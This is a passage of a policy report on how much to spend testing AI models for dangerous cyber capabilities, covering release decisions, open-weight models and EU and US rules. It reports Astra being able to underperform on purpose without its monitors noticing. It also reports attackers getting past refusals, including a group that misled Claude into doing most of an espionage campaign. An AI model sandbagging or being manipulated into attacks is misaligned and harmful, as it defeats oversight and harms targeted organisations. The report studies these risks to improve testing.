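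### Later releases in 2026

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a few vetted customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for penetration testing and exploit development, got it first. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rated High, to everyone in that tier.

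GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra did not refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Within about two months, OpenAI had shown that Astra could be made more capable than its release tests had measured. Those tests were not necessarily careless, because training may have added skills that no prompt or larger budget would have revealed, and outsiders cannot retrain a model whose weights OpenAI keeps private. They could if OpenAI published the weights, so its framework calls for tests with extra training in that case.

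The 81 Firefox flaws also show that a clean result can mean little. Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models to strengthen the browser, and GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The newer model probably found many of them because it was better, but without knowing what each search cost, nobody can tell how many an older model would have found with more money.

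The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, cost $1.2 million. OpenAI says the model helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown. That comes to about $1,270 per exploit, or $2,040 per flaw if only the previously unknown ones are counted. The search cost more than 50 times as much as a $21,300 test suite, but it also gave the kernel's maintainers flaws to fix. Developers might find it easier to justify a large test budget if they spent it on searches like this, provided they report the flaws before attackers find them.

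OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and acknowledges that these requirements slow releases. The standards cover the model's behaviour as well as its hacking ability, so the delay isn't evidence that a cyber test went badly. Anthropic continued to sell its strongest security model, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations.

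### Precaution in place of measurement

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability and applied safeguards, so it did not have to establish whether the model reached that level. This can be a sensible way to save money, because a weak test may not be worth paying for. In the earlier worked example, a test that caught only half of dangerous models was worth nothing to a developer that bore all the harm.

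Precaution also guards against errors that more testing may not remove. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that the model did this in ordinary tests, but the finding still makes a low score less reassuring. Safeguards work even if the score is wrong. They also get cheaper with use, since OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

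The main objection is that other people pay for the saving. Suppose restricting the model in the worked example costs legitimate users $80 million in work they can't do, and costs the developer $40 million. The developer is liable for all the damage from a release, and the other figures are unchanged. The table shows the expected losses, excluding the price of the test.

| Decision | Loss to the developer | Loss to everyone |
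|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | $100 million | $100 million |
| Restrict as a precaution | $40 million | $120 million |
| Use a test that catches 95% of dangerous models | $12.6 million | $27.8 million |

Without a test, the developer would rather restrict the model than release it, although restricting it is worse for everyone taken together. The test is worth $27.4 million to this developer and $92.2 million to everyone. If it cost $30 million, the developer would not buy it, and legitimate users would go without the model. This fully liable developer tests too little, as did the earlier one that bore too little of the harm, but the result is too much restriction instead of too much release.

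A short restriction avoids most of this cost. If the $120 million is the cost of restricting the model for a year, restricting it for one month while testers work costs $10 million. Adding the $27.8 million expected loss from following the test brings the total to at most $37.8 million. OpenAI presented its limits on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra as temporary. Temporary limits are easier to defend than permanent ones, as long as someone uses the time to measure what the model can do.

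Once a developer has labelled a model High, it has less reason to find out whether the rating is right. If a company treats every new model as High, the label no longer helps a buyer or insurer tell one model from another, and it doesn't show how close a model is to Critical. Assigning a rating as a precaution also works badly at the Critical level. Safeguards for a High model mostly affect its users, but a Critical rating can stop the developer's own research, so the developer has a strong reason to check it. This may be why OpenAI spent less than four weeks in doubt about Astra.

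Safeguards need testing as well. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The actual chance could differ because real attempts aren't independent and monitoring might catch the attacker first. A developer that saves money on capability tests and then tests its safeguards on a small budget is still uncertain about the risk, because it doesn't know how well those safeguards work.

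Attackers can also pass as legitimate users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security work, and Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. A safeguard strict enough to stop this would probably also have stopped some real defenders.

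Woodward and Rogoyski think some announcements about dangerous models are part of publicity campaigns by companies that need to raise very large sums. If so, a high rating brings the developer attention as well as costs, and outsiders shouldn't take a precautionary rating as evidence of ability. This suspicion is less plausible for Astra, because OpenAI reported specific exploits and disclosed flaws to the software's maintainers.

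Later events can't show whether any of these decisions was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened with the same model under the other decision. If criminals achieve little with GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards may have stopped them, or the model may never have been much use to them. Had OpenAI released it without safeguards and seen no harm, that might have been luck. Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 doesn't solve this problem, because the models, customers and safeguards all differed. A developer could learn more by admitting approved applicants in random order, then comparing the flaws that early and late users fixed. This would partly measure how much restricting access hinders defenders, but not how much harm it prevents.

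### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

A developer can also raise a model's ability after release by letting it use more computation. Google did this with Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google offered it to subscribers of its most expensive plan in early December 2025, about two weeks after launching Gemini 3 Pro. According to Noam Brown, Google released Deep Think without a separate risk report. Brown argues that developers made the mistake earlier, by not testing previous models at that level of computation.

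The reasoning is that a determined user could already get some of the extra ability, without waiting for Deep Think, by running the ordinary model many times and combining the answers. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that a preview of Deep Think scored 45.1% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and spent 100 times as much. That is about two points for each doubling of spending. If a suite of hacking tests cost $3,550 at the ordinary setting, it would cost $355,000 at 100 times the spending, which a large developer could afford.

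Google announced the Deep Think mode alongside Gemini 3 Pro but held it back for extra safety testing, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'*. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* likewise describes the release as the end of a testing period that began with Gemini 3's launch. Neither article establishes whether Google wrote a separate risk report. Private testing may have been enough for Google's own decision, but it doesn't let customers or governments check the budget or the results.

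Brown's argument works best when the new mode only runs the same model with more computation. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which announces a February 2026 upgrade, reports 84.6% on the same type of puzzle, though none of these scores measures hacking ability. A developer that had tested Gemini 3 Pro with the December level of computation could not have counted on seeing that improvement, since Google may have changed the model or its methods as well as the amount of computation. A built-in mode also gives ordinary subscribers an ability they would otherwise need skill and money to assemble.

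The two positions might be reconciled under OpenAI's rules, which require a new assessment when a major feature makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". A mode that used 100 times the usual computation might not need a new assessment if the first report covered that much, but the developer would have to test again if the report covered only the ordinary setting. Brown has proposed that safety frameworks account for "realistic high-compute use", which would push developers towards covering it in the first report. He works for a competitor of Google, but his proposal would also bind OpenAI, whose framework requires testing at the strongest settings it offers but not at the larger budgets a customer might assemble.

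### Releases that a developer can and cannot take back

Deep Think ran on Google's computers, so Google could have withdrawn it if later tests had found a danger. Hosted access can end quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Being able to withdraw a hosted model limits the harm from a missed capability, but it also makes the model less dependable for defenders.

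Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo all of its effects. Attackers keep the exploits they have already made and the data they have stolen, and OpenAI reports that some groups try to copy its models' abilities by training their own on the outputs. The developer must notice a problem before it can act, but it can watch how people use a hosted model, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, and admit users in stages. If 3,000 vetted users worked with a model and none misused it, the developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of such users would do so over the same period. That estimate would not apply to the general public, which includes people the vetting kept out.

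Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep running the model. Attackers will get more from it as scaffolds improve and budgets grow, and the developer can't withdraw it. In the earlier example of a missed capability that did $5 billion of extra harm a year, acting after three months limited the harm to $1.25 billion. With open weights, the harm continues until defences catch up or attackers could have got the same ability elsewhere. If that took a year, the harm would be $5 billion, so a test that caught the mistake would prevent four times as much harm before an open release as before a hosted one.

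How long that period lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment on 23 July, which left at most four days to act on it. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
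|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on a 32-step cyber range | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

On the range, Kimi K3 completed slightly more than the 16 steps AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, but fewer than the 22 it reported for Mythos Preview that month. If the budgets were comparable, that suggests a lag of at least three months behind the best closed models. The gap looks larger for writing exploits. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target and scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with the 100% OpenAI reported for Astra in September. A single figure for the lag would hide this difference. The results are also imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about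 45%.

The comparison used closed models with their safeguards switched off, so it overstates what an ordinary customer could do with closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal with no approved access, the practical gap between open and closed models was probably smaller than in the table.

Some security researchers say that limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA. The Kimi K3 results partly support this. By July an open model could sometimes take over a weakly defended company network, and a defender whose hosted model refused to simulate such an attack would have been worse off. Attackers with open models still seemed well behind on advanced exploits, so restricting access to the strongest closed models could give defenders more time.

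Restricting a closed model is less worthwhile when open models catch up sooner. If attackers would gain the same ability from an open model in four months, restricting a closed model that would add $5 billion of harm a year prevents at most about $1.7 billion. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A single open model release, which can't be reversed, could therefore weaken the safeguards on hosted models as well.

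OpenAI has since asked leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that one aim is to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially. Such an agreement would also have to set a test budget, because a company could otherwise score below a shared threshold by testing less.

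## How laws and public policy set thresholds and the effort of testing

Governments that write capability thresholds into law also have to decide how much testing is required to find the models that cross them. Some have avoided this decision by basing the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, which can be determined without testing it. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing.

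### What each kind of threshold costs to check

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this kind of threshold with capability and risk thresholds. The table adds the effect of each type on the cost of testing.

| Threshold | What a regulator needs to check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer's training records | A model that becomes dangerous through better tools or a larger budget |
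| Capability | Tests of the model | Abilities that appear only beyond the test budget |
| Risk | Test results, plus estimates of attackers, defences and damage | Any harm that the estimates leave out |

Training compute costs little to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of what a model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Capability is a better indicator of danger, but testing for it costs money.

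A risk threshold limits the harm itself. US aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Regulators can't check this just by watching aircraft, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, by the rule used earlier for runs that all fail. They therefore need a model of how accidents happen, and such models are still poor for AI. Expert estimates of cyber harm can differ more than tenfold.

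Koessler and colleagues still consider risk thresholds better founded than capability thresholds, because a company can set a capability threshold without working out how much harm it is accepting. Setting a limit on harm in advance also makes it harder to decide after the tests that the result is acceptable. But a company that wants to release its model has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Someone must also decide how to weigh harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

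Suppose a government accepts up to $1 billion of added harm a year. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a type of attack that costs the victim $1 million when it succeeds, and at present they always fail. An AI model that raised their success rate to 10% would cause 1,000 successful attacks and $1 billion of harm, so the capability threshold should be a 10% success rate. If criminals made 100,000 attempts, the threshold should be 1%. The harm is still uncertain, but the regulator deals with that uncertainty once, in public, so companies don't have to before every release.

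A regulator that sets the threshold at a 10% success rate must also specify the token budget for the test. The AI Security Institute's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, so it would be under the threshold with the smaller budget and over it with the larger one.

### How inference compute weakens training thresholds

Training thresholds work only if models trained with more computation are more capable. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference compute weakens this link. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times as much inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^27. It would still fall below the training thresholds set by the EU (10^25 FLOP) and California's SB 53 (10^26 FLOP).

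*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 using only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure the tradeoff between training and inference compute. He was interested in a treaty proposed by MIRI's technical governance team that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He compared models that scored 70% on the GPQA science questions and estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute. But the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, imply a factor of about 14.

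At these rates, making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute, from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 falls within that range, so the data support Ord's exchange rate, at least for science questions. Ruiloba Portilla mainly doubts that a small model can use so many tokens productively, because scores in his data level off. He concludes that Ord's argument is "weakened" and that training thresholds are "still useful", but that regulators should allow for some jump in ability from inference. Whether he is right about hacking depends on where the gains from larger inference budgets stop, which is still unsettled.

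The price of an attack also limits the danger. If the larger model could carry out an attack for $10, the same attack would cost $30,000 to $160,000 with the smaller model at the same token price. Few criminals would pay that to attack an ordinary target, but a state might pay it to attack an important one. Ord likewise expects the first threat to come from people who spend heavily on a few tasks.

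Ord's second argument is that a developer can let a model work for a long time on each problem, then train a new model to give equally good answers quickly. Repeating this might produce a much stronger model. The computation would count towards the EU threshold, but the AI Act requires oversight only once the developer puts the model on the EU market, so outsiders might not learn about the model until then. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that developers are doing this, but considers the argument harder to dismiss than Ord's first. The cost of running one general set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, which suggests that generating such training data is also getting much cheaper.

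Training thresholds can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt more models that become dangerous with large inference budgets.

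Ord suggests adding a second, lower training threshold for models built to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complicated. Regulators could also rely more on capability thresholds that assume a large inference budget. He notes that SB 53 would not permit this, but that the AI Act would, because it lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities. A training threshold is still worth keeping as a filter that is easy to apply, provided that falling below it doesn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

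### What the EU's code asks of testers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

Each company that signs must define its own measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests having understated the model's ability. The Code is unusually specific about what evaluators need:

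- Elicitation at least as good as that of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios, with tools like those that customers are expected to use
- Enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- Enough staff, and engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that lower scores
- Enough time, for which it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases

These requirements cover most of the ways tests have understated cyber capability. Twenty business days is also much longer than the few days some outside testers say they now get. It would be enough time for ten consecutive 42.6-hour runs by GPT-6 Astra on a cyber range.

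The Code sets no minimum number of tokens, attempts or dollars for testing. Whether a cheap test complies depends mostly on the attacker in the developer's scenario. For example, at $1.20 per million tokens, five runs of 2.5 million tokens cost $15. A developer could perhaps defend spending so little if its scenario involved a casual amateur, but not if it involved a gang that would spend $10,000 on one victim. Because the developer writes the scenario, it has some control over how much testing it must do.

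The AI Office can challenge that choice. Developers must send it a report on each model that describes the elicitation, the resources evaluators had and the safety margin, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary, so a customer may be unable to tell how long the test runs were.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's standard. In one entry, it credits a developer with using flexible token limits in its cyber tests. Flexible limits are better than a single fixed limit, but they can still be too low.

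Under the Code, a developer need not hire outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks".

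This exemption avoids pointless repetition, but it relies on the kind of test most likely to miss an improvement. McFadyen and colleagues found that two models can score about the same on a small budget and then diverge on a larger one. The Code calls for a wide safety margin, but a few long runs would be more informative. At $60 a run, five runs at each of ten hard tasks would cost $3,000.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of good testers therefore reduces the amount of testing that companies must do.

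The Code is stricter about changes after release than company policies have tended to be. It lists an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to update the report. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. For companies that follow the Code, this settles much of the argument over Gemini 3 Deep Think, because a mode with 100 times the usual computation would need a new assessment if it materially undermined the reasons for thinking the model safe.

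### What the EU's requirements might cost

The developer pays for its own tests and must give outside evaluators adequate resources. Tokens are a small part of the cost. A 355-run suite uses up to $21,300 in tokens, while five evaluators, at an assumed $1,000 a day each, would cost $100,000 for 20 business days.

Delay could cost far more, because if testing held up a release for the whole four weeks, it would postpone about $76 million of revenue, at the $2.7 million a day assumed earlier. In the worked example, a thorough test was worth $27.4 million to a fully liable developer, and $87.4 million to society if the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards. A four-week delay could therefore cancel all of the developer's benefit and most of society's, although some of the postponed revenue would still come in later.

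The Code requires time for evaluators, but it doesn't require a pause before release. A developer can avoid most of the delay by giving evaluators a nearly finished model a month early, though they would still need some time to check the final version. The remaining cost is then far below the benefit. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that a regulator worried about cost should focus more on when testing starts than on how many tokens it uses.

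The AI Office also needs people who can judge the reports. The experts who led the drafting called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole. Without such staff, the Office could fail to object to a weak test even when the developer describes it in full.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that companies must describe in the framework how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must update the framework at least once a year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and any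 third-party evaluations, and send the state summaries of their internal assessments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations.

A low-budget test would probably comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments. A company could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that opposes copying the law nationally, but the law firms' summaries also describe duties to publish and report rather than a testing standard.

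SB 53 may discourage companies from making precise promises about testing. A company that promised 50 million tokens per run but stopped at 2.5 million could face a penalty for not implementing its framework, while one that promised only "appropriate testing" would be much harder to fault for stopping at the same point. The law would be more useful if it required companies to publish the budget of each test, which would take them almost no effort.

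In September 2026, California added a system for outside checks of AI models. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to the bill's text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

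ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the bill's goal as an independent way to check whether safeguards work as intended. That would be better than relying on the developer's own account. But if auditors only check compliance with state law, and state law sets no minimum testing effort, a developer could pass the audit with a test that was too short. The benefit will depend on whether auditors also judge the quality of the tests.

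New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed required "reasonable" safety protocols, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That standard could make a low testing budget harder to defend than it is in California, because courts often judge whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a developer stopped its tests at 2.5 million tokens, and another $20,000 of testing would have revealed a capability that caused $500 million of damage, the comparison would count against the developer. But a court would make that comparison only after the damage, and only if someone could show that the longer test would have found the capability.

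By November 2025, legislators in Illinois and Michigan had also introduced bills that would require outside audits. Such a requirement makes it harder for a company to misreport its tests but, like SB 813, does not by itself make the tests longer.

### Four ways to write testing effort into a rule

A regulator could set a fixed minimum budget, such as 50 million tokens per run. The rule would be clear, inspectors could check compliance from the logs, and careful companies would not lose business to rivals that tested less. But the number would soon be out of date. Fifty million tokens was generous for the models of 2025, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest range used more than that.

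The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, which would be a 34-fold increase in two years. Based on AISI's fit between task length and token use, tasks 34 times as long would need about 12 to 34 times as many tokens. A minimum of 50 million tokens would therefore have to rise to between 600 million and 1.7 billion at the first review. A regulator could avoid such a large jump by putting the principle in law and letting a technical body update the number every few months.

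A minimum also doesn't restrict which tasks a developer chooses. The developer could spend 50 million tokens on problems that its model solves with one million, or on problems for which extra tokens don't help.

Alternatively, the rule could require a capability curve, which shows how the model's performance changes with the effort spent on testing. Producing one costs little more than running one long test. A bank worried about amateurs and a government worried about foreign spies could then use different points on the same curve. The regulator could also see whether performance was still improving when the test ended.

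Caparelli Piochi makes a proposal of this kind, as a technical annex to the EU's Code. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for a single call to the model, and would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. The proposal requires no research breakthrough. But a per-call limit does not cap the total reasoning used by an agent that makes hundreds of calls, or by an attacker who restarts the agent after each failure. Developers can't enforce any limit on a model with published weights, so Caparelli Piochi would require only disclosure for those models.

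If the developer chooses where a curve ends, one that stays at zero up to 10 million tokens may look more reassuring than it should. Publishing the full curve could also show criminals which attacks they can afford, so regulators may need to keep some details confidential.

The regulator could instead require **a budget matched to the attacker**, as the EU's Code does in general terms. This ties testing effort to the harm the law is meant to prevent, and the requirement does not need rewriting whenever models use more tokens. But by the earlier rule for runs that all fail, a tester has to spend about three times the attacker's budget without a success to be 95% confident that the attacker can't afford the attack. The table applies this rule to a suite of 71 tasks that the model never solves.

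| Attacker's budget for one success | Spending needed per task | Spending on 71 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $300 | $21,300 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $2.1 million |
| $10 million | $30 million | $2.1 billion |

These figures assume that runs are independent and that the attacker's tools are no better than the tester's. Almost any company that trains an advanced model can afford the first row, and any large one can afford the second. Nobody will pay for the third, so a rule that required developers to match a state's spending would be impossible to follow. For attacks by states, regulators will have to accept other evidence, such as long runs on a few important tasks and projections from them, or require safeguards without waiting for proof.

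The last option is **discretion for the developer**, which is roughly California's approach. Developers know their models best, and testing methods are changing so fast that a detailed rule could force them to spend money on tests that are no longer informative. A government could also set only the acceptable level of risk and let companies find the cheapest way to show that they meet it. The case for discretion is weaker when outsiders bear much of the harm, because the developer will tend to test too little.

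The best arguments for these options are compatible. A regulator could name the attackers of concern and their budgets, require a curve that extends at least to those budgets, and let developers choose the tasks and tools, subject to outside review. A fixed minimum would then be useful mainly to rule out tests that cost a few dollars. For attackers with up to about $10,000 to spend, the required testing would cost a large developer little compared with the possible harm.

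### Small companies and dependent testers

A $2.1 million testing bill matters much more to a start-up than to a company with billions in revenue, so strict rules could protect large companies from competition. But a dangerous model does as much damage when a small company releases it, and possibly more if the company publishes the weights. Lowering the price of the test for small companies makes more sense than accepting a weaker test.

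Under the EU's Code, small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but the Code's appendix on evaluations does not give them a smaller compute budget or less time. Governments could go further by building shared sets of tasks and paying for the tokens. At $21,300 per model, a public fund of $1 million would cover the first row of the table for 46 models. A small company whose model is clearly weaker than one already on the market could also use the exemption for similar models, if the regulator required a few long runs as a check.

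Testers also depend on developers for access to their models. The European Commission reduces this dependence for outsiders who study a model after its release. A company that signs the Code must give a suitable number of them free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and must not retaliate over what they publish. It can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These rules apply only after release, when a missed capability may already be in use. Before release, the developer picks its evaluators, although it must explain the choice to the AI Office.

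California's register of auditors may keep out firms with obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the testers and pay them with fees charged to developers, so that developers couldn't reward a tester for finding nothing. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well and the legal power to obtain access to models before release.
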